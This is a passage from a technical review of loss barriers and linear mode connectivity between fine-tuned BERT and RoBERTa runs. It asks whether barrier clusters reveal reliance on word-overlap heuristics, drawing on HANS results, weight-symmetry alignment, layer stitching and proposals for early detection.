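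This correction can remove too little, because the sampling noise in MNLI accuracy is at least about 0.23 points, roughly the whole spread within a cluster, and a score that noisy corrects only partly for true accuracy. It can also remove too much. If reliance on word overlap itself lowers MNLI accuracy, the correction removes part of the effect under study. Comparing models of similar accuracy directly therefore helps. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 84.2%, and if the larger cluster's scores follow a bell curve, about 14 of its 88 models scored lower. These could be compared with the 12 models in the smaller cluster.

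Controlling for accuracy matters more when fine-tuning is unstable. Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-large 1,000 times; the cluster study used BERT-base. After removing the noise from the finite test set, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 points for BERT-large. A small cluster of BERT-large runs might therefore just be the runs that trained badly.

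Gaps and accuracy should be measured on separate examples. The gaps can be measured on training examples and accuracy on the validation set. Splitting the validation set in half would also work, but on MNLI it would raise the minimum noise in accuracy from about 0.23 to 0.33 points, so training examples are preferable for the gaps.

Finally, a new study should cluster the same models by plain distance and compare how well the distance clusters and the barrier clusters predict the diagnostic score. A regression that includes a model's position by both measures can show whether barriers improve the prediction beyond distance alone, especially if tested on held-out runs. If they don't, distance is the better tool for ranking models, since it gives the same information in minutes.

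## Checking whether a barrier reflects a different function

Diagnosing heuristics with loss barriers assumes that two models follow different rules if there is a barrier between them and the same rule if there isn't. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, so each needs its own evidence.

Two models can follow different rules and have no barrier between them. Suppose a linear model predicts a number y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both inputs equal y in all the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input, and (0, 1) only the second. In every mixture of the two, the weights add up to 1, so every mixture predicts the training data perfectly. But on a new example with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, the first model predicts 5 and the second 2. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* mentions linear models as an exception for this reason.

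### Two identical functions with a barrier between them

The opposite failure comes from weight symmetries, which are changes to a network's weights that don't affect its outputs. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs.

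| Network | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B compute the same function, the absolute value of x, but their mixture always outputs zero. If the correct answer is the absolute value and the loss is squared error, A and B each have a loss of 0 on these two inputs, and the mixture has a loss of 9. Swapping B's neurons makes it identical to A, and the barrier disappears.

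To rule out barriers caused only by the order of the neurons, researchers align the networks before interpolating, by searching for the reordering of one network's neurons that best matches the other's. They can't try every order, because even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the layers of real networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons. A barrier may therefore remain after alignment only because the search didn't find the right order.

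### Fifty transformers that agree despite their barriers

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) provides the clearest example in trained networks. Konda trained 50 small transformers, from different random starting weights, to classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. These curves have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Each network received 128 numbers derived from counts of the equation's solutions modulo primes. The networks were right about 99% of the time.

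Konda interpolated between all 1,225 pairs of 50 networks and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy along the line. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with an average of 0.56. At 0.89, the worst mixture got only 11% of the curves right, well below the 50% expected by chance. Yet every pair of original networks agreed on at least 98.8% of the test curves. Someone who looked only at the barriers might have concluded that each network followed a different rule.

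The agreement is weak evidence of a shared rule, because the networks' accuracy alone guarantees most of it. Each network mislabels about 0.9% of the curves, so two networks can disagree on at most about 1.8% and must agree on at least about 98.2%. Konda also measured agreement only in-distribution, but the 100 BERT runs agreed on most ordinary MNLI pairs and still diverged on HANS.

The networks' internals are better evidence. In all 50 networks, first-layer attention, which controls how much a transformer draws from each input position, concentrated on prime-numbered positions. For curves of rank 0, Konda could also predict a quantity closely related to rank from each network's internal summary of the curve, with an average R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect prediction). In the one network Konda studied in detail, the input weights of the most informative neuron had a correlation of 0.95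 with the weights in the Mestre–Nagao sum, a known formula for estimating rank. Checks of the other networks showed the same broad structure.

The 50 networks therefore probably use much the same method, although the study has no test set like HANS that could reveal a different one. Konda attributes the barriers to weight symmetries but did not align the networks to test this.

### Why a shared pretrained start weakens the objection

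Konda's networks started from different random weights, which makes differences in neuron order almost inevitable. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* explains that reordering the neurons in a network's starting weights and training it in the same way produces the same solution with its neurons reordered. Every order of the random starting weights is equally likely, so every order of the solution is too.

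When every run fine-tunes the same pretrained BERT, each neuron starts with the same connections, so two neurons would have to exchange roles during a short period of training for their order to differ between runs. The classifier head starts from random weights, but it is a single layer with no hidden neurons to reorder.

The pattern of barriers is also hard to explain by reordered neurons. If each BERT run had reordered its neurons independently, almost every pair would have a barrier, as in Konda's study, but barriers are low within each of the two clusters. Reordering could produce this pattern only if the same neurons had swapped places in a dozen separate runs and few other swaps had occurred anywhere.

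A symmetry leaves a network's answers unchanged on every input, including those in HANS, so it can't explain why the two MNLI clusters score so differently on HANS-LO. The clusters do compute different functions, but it's uncertain whether that difference causes the barrier.

Juneja and colleagues looked for reorderings directly by applying an existing alignment method to the neurons within each attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention in a layer. The best match was the original order. They concluded that the basins are probably separate even allowing for reordering, but acknowledged that they might have missed some reorderings. They give no figures for this test and mention only neurons within heads, so it may not have covered the order of the heads themselves or of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately.

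### Symmetries beyond reordering

Transformers have other symmetries that a search for reorderings can't find. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe several of them:

| Part of the transformer | Change that leaves the outputs the same |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | Reordering its neurons |
| Set of attention heads | Reordering the heads, or dividing one head's output between two heads |
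| Inside an attention head | Transforming one weight matrix and undoing the change in the matrix that multiplies it |
| Residual stream (the running summary of each word, which every layer reads and adds to) | Rotating or reflecting the whole stream |

Theus and colleagues trained small transformers from separate starting weights and compared several ways of aligning them. Activation matching pairs up parts that respond similarly to the same inputs. Weight matching pairs up parts with similar weights, without using any data. Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and trains the alignment itself to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. The loss barriers were as follows:

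| Alignment | Image transformers, CIFAR-10 | Image transformers, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, only reordering in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering removed much of each barrier, but only learned rotations completely removed the barriers between the image transformers. The learned alignment kept almost the same order of neurons and heads as weight matching but changed the rotation of the residual stream, mostly by small angles. So weight matching can leave a substantial barrier even when its result is close to a much better alignment.

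This makes the test by Juneja and colleagues less reassuring than it seemed in 2022. For example, finding no reordering within heads doesn't rule out a small rotation of the residual stream. However, Theus and colleagues didn't examine fine-tuning runs from a shared start, and the arguments from the two clusters also apply to rotations. A rotation would have to be nearly the same in all 12 models of the smaller cluster, and it couldn't change their HANS-LO scores. A rotation also may not be an exact symmetry of BERT, which normalizes the residual stream in a different place from GPT-2.

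A direct test would apply learned matching to pairs of BERT models from the same cluster and from different clusters. If matching removed the barriers between clusters, it would show that models with different rules can be linearly connected once aligned. It wouldn't show that the models follow the same rule, because alignment doesn't change a model's answers. The original barriers might still help identify the clusters, but they would no longer be evidence that the two rules are incompatible.

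### Defining a mechanism by what a model ignores

Testing whether a barrier implies a different rule requires a definition of "different" that doesn't mention barriers. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* uses the changes in the input that a model ignores. It assumes that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each image, and that one can alter a single factor while leaving the others alone:

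```
f ignores factor i if
    loss of f on the data  =  average loss of f after setting factor i to random values

f and g have the same mechanism if they ignore the same factors
```

A model that identifies cows by their shape and one that relies on grass could score equally well on ordinary photographs, where cows usually stand on grass. Changing the background would affect only the second model's predictions.

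The paper conjectures that if a barrier remains between two networks after alignment, they use different mechanisms. To test this, the researchers added artificial cues to standard image collections. In one collection, the position of a small box revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained without boxes learned to recognize the objects. Moving the box to a random position hurt only the networks trained with boxes. The straight line between a network trained with boxes and one trained without them had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match.

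They also took networks that used the box and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. When the box had only partly predicted the class in the original training, the result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At small and medium rates, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. When the box had predicted the class perfectly, a barrier and a change of mechanism appeared even at a small rate. In these experiments, a barrier appeared when the mechanism changed and not when it stayed the same.

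### Creating a barrier on purpose

The evidence so far shows that barriers and mechanisms change together. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* also reports experiments that deliberately created barriers. The researchers took networks that relied on a cue, fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without the cue, and added two terms to the training loss. The barrier term pushed the loss toward 1 along the line between the fine-tuned network and the original. The invariance term made the network's internal representations of images with and without the cue more alike.

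For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the cue was a colored box, which had been present in 60% of the original training images. Accuracy after fine-tuning was:

| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Photograph replaced, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| Invariance term only | 44.7% | 99.8% | 17.5% | 81.6% |
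| Both terms | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |

The last column shows how often a network predicts the cue's class when the photograph shows something else. Ordinary fine-tuning left the network almost entirely dependent on the cue. Adding the invariance term alone changed little, but adding the barrier term as well made the network rely mainly on the photograph. The network still depended somewhat on the cue, since its accuracy was higher with a correct cue than with none.

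The barrier term alone sometimes had an unwanted effect. In a dataset where the cue was a second picture attached to the photograph, one network scored 66% without the cue but 21% with the correct cue. The researchers think the network had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. Such a network differs from the original and is separated from it by a barrier, but it still uses the cue. This supports treating a barrier as a sign of some difference between networks rather than a particular one.

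### What the proof covers

The paper also proves a result for networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data perfectly. The data contains two attributes, and either is enough to predict the label. One is simpler than the other, which means that separating the labels with it takes fewer straight-line pieces. The argument has three steps:

1. If every mixture of two networks also fits the data perfectly, corresponding neurons in the two must be active on the same inputs.
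2. If the networks use attributes of different complexity, their neurons are active with different frequencies, so no reordering can make them correspond.
3. Networks that use attributes of different complexity therefore can't be linearly connected, even after reordering.

The proof shows that networks with certain different mechanisms have a barrier. This is the converse of the conjecture that networks with a barrier have different mechanisms. The proof therefore supports inferring a similar rule when there is no barrier, within its simplified setting.

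Proving this direction of the conjecture would require showing that two networks with the same mechanism can always be connected. The researchers argue that two networks can be connected if their neurons can be reordered so that matching neurons are active on the same inputs, but they don't prove that networks with the same mechanism always meet this condition. The evidence is experimental. In their simulations, networks that used the same attribute could be connected, sometimes only after reordering.

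Several of the assumptions don't fit BERT. The fine-tuned models get about 16% of the MNLI validation pairs wrong, and it is harder to change a single independent factor in an English sentence than to move a box in a picture. The definition is also all-or-nothing, whereas the MNLI clusters differ only in how much they rely on word overlap.

Another limitation is that the researchers considered only reordering, because they thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter for networks found by ordinary training. That assumption may be reasonable for the convolutional image networks they used, but the rotations found by Theus and colleagues show that it is not safe for transformers.

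### Curved paths and the meaning of "basin"

The curved low-loss paths in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* join networks that used the box to networks that used the objects. For networks A and B, such a path has the form

```
point at t  =  (1 − t)²A  +  2t(1 − t)C  +  t²B,     0 ≤ t ≤ 1
```

C is a third set of weights that bends the curve. The researchers trained C to lower the loss at random points along the curve, so the curve depends on the data they used. A curve trained on one kind of image did not keep the loss low when they removed or randomized the cue.

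Such paths are unsurprising given a theorem the paper cites. Under mild conditions, a network with just one spare neuron in each layer has a continuous zero-loss path between any two zero-loss solutions, even if they use different mechanisms.

Juneja and colleagues built their curved path between two dissimilar BERT models from straight segments, which they trained for about 720 steps. Only HANS-LO performance worsened along the path. They conclude that the low-loss region contains many models that follow shallow heuristics, and remark that training still finds models that generalize better.

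The two MNLI clusters are separate basins by the straight-line definition, but not in the everyday sense of a basin, which has higher ground on all sides. The curved path shows that the clusters aren't enclosed in this way, so they could be two parts of one winding valley. Juneja and colleagues describe the clusters as distinct local minima, which is too strong if it means that every route between them goes uphill.

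The choice of definition affects what one can conclude from the same measurements. For weight averaging, only the straight line matters, because the average lies on it. A straight-line barrier alone doesn't show that a model is trapped, since training doesn't have to follow a straight line. A low-loss curved path doesn't show that the model can escape, either, because noise in training can push it back, as Di Carlo and colleagues found for image classifiers.

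### Comparing the layers of different runs

Comparing the models' internal representations is a way to check for differences without interpolating. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the ten BERT runs with the highest HANS-LO accuracy and the ten with the lowest, drawn from the same 100 runs that Juneja and colleagues used. Their main comparisons used ordinary MNLI examples rather than HANS.

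Among other methods, Brown and colleagues used stitching, which combines the early layers of one model with the later layers of another. Some versions add a small trained layer at the join to translate between the models. They left this layer out for BERT, so the later layers had to work directly with the output of the other model's early layers. They tested 45 pairs within each group and 100 pairs between the groups.

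Stitching two models from the same group barely reduced MNLI accuracy, wherever they were joined. Stitching models from different groups also barely reduced it when the join was early. Accuracy dropped clearly only when one model supplied more than the first 9 of the 12 layers and a model from the other group supplied the rest. The two groups therefore seem to process sentences in compatible ways until the last few layers.

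This result also bears on the symmetry objection. If one group's residual stream were a rotated or reordered version of the other's, the later layers of one model would receive scrambled input from the other at every join. Early joins do little harm to performance, which rules out any large rotation or reordering of the stream. A difference confined to the last layers can't come from this symmetry, because the rotation or reordering must be the same throughout the network. Stitching doesn't test the order of neurons inside a feed-forward layer, since that order has no effect on the layer's output.

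The other method was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs. For features F and G, with one row per input and each column centered on zero, it can be written as

```
CKA  =  ‖FᵀG‖²  /  ( ‖FᵀF‖ · ‖GᵀG‖ )
```

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of features have the same structure. Rotating or reordering the features of one model leaves CKA unchanged, so low similarity can't come from those symmetries.

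CKA also showed the two groups diverging only in the late layers. (One sentence in the paper says that CKA was higher between the groups than within them. This is probably a slip, since it would mean that models from different groups were more similar, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.) When Brown and colleagues combined the values for all layers into one distance, the two groups formed separate clusters.

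These results make it more likely that the MNLI barriers come from a real difference in computation. The evidence is indirect, however, because Brown and colleagues chose the models by HANS-LO score rather than by their barriers. They describe the two groupings as essentially equivalent, but the larger cluster also contains low-scoring models, some of which may be among the bottom ten. The comparison also leaves out the 80 models in the middle. Repeating it for all 100 models, grouped by convexity gap, would show whether a late-layer difference accompanies the barrier even when two models have similar HANS-LO scores.

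### Shared attention heads within one model

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, asked a related question about a single BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. They searched for subnetworks that kept only some of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers but gave nearly the same answers as the full model on ordinary examples. Each removed part always outputs its average value, regardless of the input. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds for each target subnetwork size.

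Subnetworks that omitted half of the parts stayed within about 3 points of the full model's MNLI accuracy but generalized differently from one another. One scored 41% on HANS pairs with subject and object swapped and 18% on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The actor ran." Another scored 20% and 50%. Subnetworks that omitted 70% of the parts still had an MNLI accuracy of about 75%, but almost all of them failed nearly every HANS test.

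The same nine heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, far more overlap than chance would produce, so the subnetworks did not contain entirely separate sets of heads for shallow rules and syntax. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them mainly connected words that occur in both sentences, as one would expect of heads that detect word overlap.

One might expect that removing these heads would make the model rely less on word overlap. It had the opposite effect:

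| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | HANS, subject and object swapped | HANS, prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% |
| The most important core head | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% |
| Three core heads | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% |

Without the three core heads, the model got nearly every swapped pair wrong, but its MNLI accuracy fell by only about 3 points. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model's better performance on syntax depends on other heads that build on the core's output.

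These removal experiments are stronger evidence than the attention patterns alone. In Konda's elliptic-curve network, for example, the position that received the most attention was not among the ten with the largest effect on the answer, and the most influential position received almost no attention.

### Whether the two pictures fit together

The two BERT studies are compatible. The three core heads in the table are in layers 2 to 4, where stitching models from different groups barely affects performance. Fine-tuned BERT models may all detect repeated words in their early layers and differ in how their later layers use this information. A model that relies on word overlap would treat the repetition as a sign of entailment, whereas a syntax-aware model would combine it with information about how the words fit together.

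The match is still incomplete. Bhaskar and colleagues compared parts of one model, while Brown and colleagues compared separate runs, so nobody has shown that both MNLI clusters share the same core. The core also includes heads in layers 8 to 10, near or beyond the point where the runs diverge. The model Bhaskar and colleagues studied got 87% of the swapped pairs right, while the best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs got 66%, so that model may have developed syntactic abilities that none of those runs had.

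The heuristic core also makes the barrier between the clusters harder to explain. If a syntax-aware model were just a word-overlap model with extra heads, interpolation might strengthen those heads gradually without raising the MNLI loss. The barrier suggests that the two models' later layers conflict, perhaps because they encode or use the shared information in incompatible ways.

Interpolating one part of the network at a time could help locate such a conflict. For two models from different clusters, one could interpolate only the last three layers and the classifier head while keeping one model's earlier layers, then interpolate only the earlier layers while keeping the rest. If a barrier appeared only in the first case, that would link it to the late-layer difference found by stitching. Pruning several models from each cluster would show whether they share a heuristic core.

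## Detecting a heuristic early in fine-tuning

The comparisons so far used finished models. Behavioral commitment also requires that a run keep its rule as training continues, which researchers can check only by following the same run over time. If runs settle on a heuristic early, researchers could examine a partly trained model and stop the run if it is heading for a bad one.

### Three snapshots of the QQP runs

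Juneja and colleagues asked whether the QQP models in the smaller cluster just needed more training to reach the larger one. They computed the convexity gaps between all 100 runs at three stages of fine-tuning and compared the models' positions relative to the two cluster centers.

Models in the smaller cluster that were near the boundary drifted toward the larger one. Models near the center of either cluster moved closer to it, and some runs became increasingly disconnected from the rest. Juneja and colleagues conclude that a basin can trap a run, and that one can detect early in training whether the final model will follow a particular heuristic.

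The three stages were probably steps 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110, because Hugging Face's *bert_ft_qqp-1*, the page for one of these runs on a model-sharing website, has PAWS-QQP results for exactly those steps. Each step used 32 question pairs, which gives the following timeline:

| Step | Passes through the data | Share of steps completed | Share of the summed learning rate still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
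| 15,000 | 1.3 | 44% | 35% |
| 25,000 | 2.2 | 73% | 8% |
| 34,110 | 3.0 | 100% | 0% |

The last column adds up the learning rate over all steps, as a rough measure of how much the weights can still move. It assumes that the rate rose during the first 10% of training and then fell in a straight line to zero. (The paper describes the falling schedule as one for weight decay, which is probably a slip.)

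If these were the stages, the first snapshot came almost halfway through training. In that case, the experiment shows that most QQP models stay in their cluster late in training, but it doesn't show when they entered it.

The falling learning rate could also explain why models stay in their cluster. After step 25,000, updates are so small that a model might stay there even without a barrier. Smaller updates also make training less noisy, which could let models settle closer to the bottom of their basin and so explain part of the movement toward the centers. If central models still stayed in their cluster after further training at a higher learning rate, the case that barriers trap them would be much stronger.

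Juneja and colleagues did not test whether an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) can predict a run's final heuristic. Such a test would count how often the prediction was right for runs that were not used to develop the prediction method. They list early detection as future work in their discussion. The choice of QQP is another limitation, because its two clusters score almost alike on PAWS-QQP. A model that stays in its cluster is therefore not necessarily keeping a recognizable heuristic.

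### What longer training changes

The QQP runs stopped after three passes through the data, and other studies found large changes in behavior over five or six. Bandel and colleagues tested models of several sizes on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one pass through MNLI and again after six:

| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS, non-entailed half | HANS, average of both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
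| BERT-mini | 71.8% → 76.0% | 3.8% → 35.3% | 49.5% → 49.5% |
| BERT-medium | 79.0% → 81.0% | 13.4% → 33.7% | 49.0% → 52.3% |
| BERT-base | 83.8% → 84.5% | 3.6% → 43.5% | 50.5% → 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 84.9% → 85.8% | 27.6% → 68.0% | 59.4% → 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9% → 87.1% | 9.7% → 76.8% | 54.6% → 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8% → 89.3% | 81.4% → 92.4% | 90.6% → 96.0% |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that models adopt the word-overlap heuristic early and abandon it later, and that larger models rely on it less. The last column supports this for BERT-large and the two RoBERTa models, which got better at telling the two halves apart. The three smaller BERT models, including the BERT-base used in the cluster study, mostly just answered "entailment" less often.

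To explain the effect of size, Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger pretrained models learn better from rare examples, such as the few MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristic. They compared how well models predicted hidden words in new Wikipedia sentences. BERT-large's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 4% lower than BERT-base's on common kinds of sentences and 15% lower on unusual ones. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the same ability improves the HANS scores.

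Longer training had less effect on other tasks. On PAWS-QQP pairs that are not paraphrases, RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose from 9.3% to 21.9%. Two sizes of ELECTRA, another pretrained model, each improved by about 18 points on these pairs but barely changed on a reading-comprehension test. Bandel and colleagues did not test BERT on paraphrases. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned it on QQP for 40,000 steps of 256 pairs, or about 28 passes through the data, and it still got only 14.8% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP right.

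Bhaskar and colleagues also tracked when the change happens on MNLI by fine-tuning BERT for five passes over the training data and testing it every 500 steps. MNLI accuracy leveled off early. Accuracy on some HANS constructions began to rise much later, and on several others it never improved.

They then searched each checkpoint for the smallest subnetwork that came within 3 points of the full model's accuracy. Its size stayed about the same throughout training for ordinary MNLI examples, but for HANS it grew sharply as accuracy rose. The nine heads of the heuristic core were already in the subnetworks just before the rise, so the model seems to have added to its early method instead of replacing it.

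Later training can also make some answers worse. When Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for ten passes through the training data, its accuracy on some entailed HANS pairs declined toward the end.

### Shrinking gaps in a student project

In a student project for a Stanford course, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, Thaman fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa on a tenth of QQP and a tenth of MNLI. The project measured the convexity gap between two seeds instead of their behavior. For every model and task, the gap was smaller at the end of fine-tuning than at the start. For BERT, it fell by 0.01 on QQP and by 0.49 on MNLI.

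Two seeds can't show whether clusters exist, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that some QQP runs became more disconnected. If 12% of runs belong to a smaller cluster, two random runs have a 79% chance of belonging to the same cluster. If they do, a shrinking gap between them would match what Juneja and colleagues saw within clusters. The training was also far longer, with 160,000 steps amounting to roughly 150 passes over the small dataset.

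The project's measurements are also inconsistent. Thaman introduced an "improved" convexity gap, the largest convexity gap on any part of the line. The ordinary convexity gap already covers every part of the line, so the two should be equal. Yet for BERT on MNLI, the improved gap fell by 0.39 and the ordinary gap fell by 0.49. At least one of the calculations must be inaccurate, so the project is weak evidence about how gaps change.

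### Whether the findings conflict

The cluster study and the studies of longer training mostly measured different things. Juneja and colleagues tracked the positions of QQP models relative to one another, whereas the studies of longer training found the clearest changes in behavior on MNLI. All the runs could come to rely less on word overlap while staying in their clusters.

Even so, such a change would weaken the case for behavioral commitment. If a model's HANS-LO accuracy rises from 10% to 60% while it stays in its basin, the model is committed to a region of weights but not to a rule. HANS-LO accuracy varies widely within the larger MNLI cluster, so models in the same basin can behave differently.

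The late rise also suggests another explanation for the MNLI clusters, which is that the smaller one may consist of slow runs that would have caught up with more training. The 100 public runs stopped after three passes, perhaps while some were still improving on HANS and others had not yet started to improve. The barrier between the clusters and their reversed order on the constituent pairs are evidence against this explanation, but neither rules it out. Training the 12 models in the smaller cluster for several more passes, with a fresh learning-rate schedule, would test it directly. If they crossed into the larger cluster, the split would reflect when training stopped.

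### Training the classifier head first

The clusters nearly disappear when the classifier head is trained first, with the pretrained network fixed, before everything is trained together. Kumar and colleagues proposed this method, called LP-FT (linear probing, then full fine-tuning), in 2022 to keep fine-tuning from distorting the pretrained network's representations.

When Juneja and colleagues used LP-FT on MNLI, the convexity gaps became much smaller and the clear division into clusters disappeared, although a slight outlier remained. The probable reason is that the first stage is a convex problem. With the network fixed, the score for each label is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the usual classification loss is a convex function of those scores. For any two heads A and B, the loss therefore satisfies

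```
L(αA + (1 − α)B)  ≤  αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B),     0 ≤ α ≤ 1
```

For example, with two labels, the loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the correct label's score minus the other label's. If head A gives s = −1 and head B gives s = 3, their losses are 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. The head halfway between them gives s = 1 and has a loss of 0.31.

There can be no loss barrier between two heads, and training the head can't get stuck in separate basins. If the first stage lasts long enough, every run ends it with nearly the same predictions, whatever the head's random starting weights. In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient reaches the pretrained layers through a random head, so different seeds push those layers in different directions from the first step.

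Before fine-tuning begins, two BERT runs differ only in their heads, so convexity also means that the convexity gap between them is zero. A fall in the gap, like the one Thaman reports for BERT, must therefore start from a later checkpoint, after the gap has grown.

The second stage of LP-FT is not convex, so runs can still separate there. Barriers may also have causes other than the head's starting weights, since the CoLA runs apparently all started from the same head and one of the 48 still ended up separated from the rest. But the effect of LP-FT suggests that the start of fine-tuning strongly influences which basin a run reaches, which is encouraging for early detection. This fits *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, which reports that networks sharing an early part of training often end up linearly connected.

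LP-FT removed the clusters, but HANS-LO scores shifted only slightly, so the reliance on word overlap remained. Juneja and colleagues also point out that ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models, helps less when the models are more similar.

### How to test early prediction

A proper test would predict the behavior of new runs before they finish. It could proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune a reference set of about 100 models and save each one at, for example, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of training, as well as at the end.
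2. Define the outcome in advance, such as a final HANS-LO accuracy below 16%. Using behavior as the outcome tests the heuristic directly, whereas using the final cluster would only test whether early gaps predict later gaps.
3. Choose a prediction rule on the reference set. A simple rule takes a run's average gap, measured on training examples, to reference models that ended below the cutoff and subtracts its average gap to the others. All the models should be at the same step, because otherwise the gaps may partly reflect how long each has trained.
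4. Freeze the rule, including the checkpoint and the threshold. Spectral clustering computes new coordinates for every matrix, so repeating it with the new runs included would change the rule.
5. Fine-tune models with new seeds, record the predictions at the chosen checkpoint, and finish the training.
6. Compare the predictions with the outcomes, then train some of the runs for several more passes to see whether the outcomes last.

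Part of this is possible without new fine-tuning. The public files for one of the QQP runs include weights saved at steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000, 30,000 and 34,110 (Hugging Face, *bert_ft_qqp-14*, 2022). If the other runs have the same checkpoints, one could build a rule on 60 runs and test it on the remaining 40. But this would test prediction only from 44% of training onward, and on the task where the clusters differ least in behavior.

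### Why 88% accuracy can be worthless

Suppose that 12 of 100 new runs end up relying heavily on word overlap, the same share as in the smaller MNLI cluster. A rule that always predicts the majority outcome is right 88% of the time without looking at the models, and it finds none of the 12. A rule that flags 20 runs and catches 9 of the 12 is slightly less accurate but much more useful:

| Rule | Accuracy | Minority runs found | Majority runs correctly passed | Balanced accuracy |
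|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the majority | 88% | 0 of 12 | 88 of 88 | 50% |
| Flag 20 runs, 9 of them correctly | 86% | 9 of 12 | 77 of 88 | 81% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so a rule that ignores the models scores only 50%. If the rule gives probabilities instead, one can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always predicting 12% gives a Brier score of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106, and a useful rule must score lower.

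One hundred new runs would still be too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding 9 of 12 minority runs, for example, would be consistent with a true rate from about 43% to 95%. A convincing test would need several hundred runs.

Early gaps should also predict better than simpler measures taken at the same checkpoint, such as validation loss, distance between the weights and, most importantly, the HANS-LO score itself.

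### The cost compared with a diagnostic set

Checking one new model against ten reference models takes about 14 minutes. Running the new model on all 5,000 HANS-LO pairs would take about a minute and a half at the same speed, and would measure the behavior directly.

Early stopping would save little compute with a model as small as BERT. A QQP run takes about five GPU-hours, so stopping a bad run after 10% of training saves 4.5 hours. If 12% of runs are bad, the average saving is 0.54 hours per run, or about 0.31 after subtracting the barrier check. Unlike a diagnostic set, the barrier method needs reference models. Building the reference set and its final matrix takes about 614 GPU-hours, so the method would save compute overall only after about 2,000 runs, even if every prediction were right.

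Barriers would be more useful if they could show which runs will improve on HANS before a diagnostic set can. The curves from Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this might be possible before HANS accuracy starts to rise, when all the runs may fail the same examples and their scores would reveal little about which will improve. If the barriers between runs already differed at that stage, they might predict the later split. One could first test this by saving checkpoints from MNLI runs every few hundred steps and checking whether the clusters appear before the HANS-LO scores diverge.

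## Applying the method to other models and tasks

The link between barriers and heuristics is clearest for one model on one task, BERT-base on MNLI. For the method to work elsewhere, loss barriers must separate the fine-tuned models into groups, and models in different groups must use different heuristics. Several studies have looked for barriers in other language models, but most did not test the models on anything like HANS.

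### RoBERTa has barriers but no clear clusters

Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective and different settings. The barriers between fine-tuned RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models did not form clear clusters, and they did better on HANS-LO.

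This result shows only that the barriers between RoBERTa runs have no simple pattern, not that the runs share one basin. Suppose four models have two gaps of 0.02 and four gaps of 0.10. If the small gaps are A–B and C–D, the models form two clusters. If the small gaps are A–B and B–C, then B is close to both A and C, but A and C are far from each other. The gap sizes are the same in both cases, but in the second, no division into two groups keeps every small gap inside a group and every large gap between groups.

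Without clusters, one can't diagnose a new RoBERTa model by finding the group it belongs to. The barriers may still reflect differences in behavior that HANS-LO doesn't measure, or they could come from differences that don't affect the answers much. Testing the same models on other diagnostic sets would help tell these explanations apart.

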